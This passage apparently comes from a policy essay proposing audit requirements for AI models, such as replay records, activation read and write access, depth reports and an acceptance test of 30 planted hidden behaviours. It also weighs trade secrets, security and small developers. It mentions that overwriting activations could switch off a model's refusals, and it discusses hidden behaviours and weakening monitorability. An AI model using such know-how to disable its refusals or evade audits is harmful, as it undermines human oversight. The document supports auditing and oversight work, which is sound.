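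3. **Deletion.** The auditor can remove any token from everything the model has stored about the text and recompute what follows. The provider states what takes the token's place and whether the model encountered such gaps in training.
4. **Read and write access.** The auditor can read and overwrite every value that passes between layers, loops or tokens, each time the model uses it. Writing a value back unchanged must leave the output unchanged.
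5. **Depth report.** The provider reports opaque serial depth over a whole response as a multiple of a named open model's depth, and an outside expert verifies it. Above 1.5 times, the provider must publish its reasons for the design and its evidence that audits still work.
6. **Acceptance test.** An independent body plants 30 hidden behaviours, each in a separate copy of the model. Auditors using the interface must correctly describe at least 24 of them within 20 business days.

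The replay item counts matching decisions, and the texts don't have to be identical. A provider that can't match 198 out of 200 decisions with its normal software would have to use deterministic inference for decisions it may need to replay.

A larger acceptance test can more reliably distinguish readily auditable models from poorly auditable ones. Suppose auditors find each planted behaviour independently, with a probability of 60% in a poorly auditable model and 90% in a readily auditable one. With 10 behaviours and a pass mark of 8, the poorly auditable model would pass 17% of the time and the readily auditable one would fail 7% of the time. With 30 behaviours and a pass mark of 24, these error rates fall to about 2% and 3%.

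Redwood Research suggests that a correct description could include what the model does, what motives explain it, what triggers it, and what kind of training might have caused it. It also wants planted behaviours to be at least as hard to find as problems in current production models. Promoting a dessert brand in every answer, for example, would be too easy to find. A second team should attempt the same test with access only to text. If that team found as many behaviours as the first, the interface would have added little.

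### Applying the draft to three designs

A mixture-of-experts model could meet the replay and freezing items with modest storage. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 experts per token in each of 48 layers, so recording its choices at one byte each takes 384 bytes per token. Before compression, a case with 1,200 tokens needs about 460 kilobytes, and a million such cases need about 460 gigabytes. Storing the routing weights would take more space, but a deterministic rerun can recompute them. The acceptance test would be harder, because gradients don't capture changes in which experts are chosen, so auditors would have to run more real patches in the same 20 days.

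The wording of the deletion item matters in a hybrid model. If the rule required only the removal of a token's entry from the key-value cache, Qwen3.5 could meet it while three quarters of its layers kept traces of the name in their recurrent states. The wording "everything the model has stored" covers those states too. To comply, the provider would restore the states from just before the name and process the text after it again. The states would also count as values that pass between tokens, so the auditor could copy them from Anna's run into Aisha's.

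The access item includes the words "each time the model uses it" because a looped model uses the same layers more than once. If an interface offered only one setting for layer 12, an edit would affect that layer in every loop, and the auditor couldn't find out in which loop the name mattered. In the depth report, a model that runs the reference model's layers twice would have a multiple of 2, so its provider would have to publish its reasons and evidence. The same would apply to a standard model with twice as many layers. OpenAI's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 wouldn't satisfy the depth item, because GPT-4's architecture isn't public.

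All three designs could meet the first five items, and so could a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, if its developer explained the enormous depth. Only the acceptance test could show that a design was too hard to audit. Nobody knows yet how many of the 30 behaviours auditors would find in any of these models, so the first results should help set the pass mark.

### Trade secrets and security

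Developers have good reasons to protect their architectures. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as willing in principle to share relevant details with evaluators, but warning that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". A depth multiple reveals little by itself, but the access item reveals much more, since an auditor who can patch every layer can count them. Even from logits, an auditor who collects enough of them can usually calculate the model's width. The model computes logits by multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix, so all its logit vectors lie in a space with no more dimensions than the width.

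Auditors need to see such details, so protecting them means restricting who the auditors are and what they may take away. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought from internal models with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. For published documents, California's approach to redactions is a useful model. A developer may remove trade secrets but must describe and justify what it removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

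Write access is also a security risk, because anyone who can overwrite activations may be able to switch off a model's refusals and obtain dangerous information. A remote service can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by logging every edit, restricting how much data leaves and admitting only vetted auditors. For the loan audit, the provider could restrict sessions to loan applications, but auditors looking for hidden behaviours need much more freedom and should probably work on the provider's premises.

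### Small developers and premature standards

Thirty modified copies of a model and a month of expert work would be a small expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. The EU Code lets small signatories provide less detail and ask the AI Office for support. New York's law applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A revenue threshold is easy to check but could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The California Legislature recognised in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be needed.

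A threshold based on computing power has the opposite problem. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The sample requirement instead compares each model with the best public models of six months earlier, so it follows the frontier. Small developers who publish their weights would also meet much of the access item automatically. Those who build on an existing open model could rely on that model's acceptance test for the architecture, but not for behaviour that their own training added.

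The objection that standards would be premature is harder to answer. Methods for auditing a model's internals are still experimental, and a law that required activation patching could oblige developers to support it long after a better method had replaced it. But waiting is also risky, because design decisions made now will determine what auditors can do later. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

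A regulator could reduce the risk by introducing the items at different times. Replay records and depth reports use existing methods, and nobody can reconstruct a missing replay record, so those items could come first. The interface could follow once developers had tested it with a few auditors. The acceptance test could begin as a pilot in which auditors publish the results but no model can fail. The leaders of the EU drafting process recommended reviewing their chapter about every two years, and a similar review could replace the reference model, update the list of planted behaviours and remove any item that no longer helped auditors.
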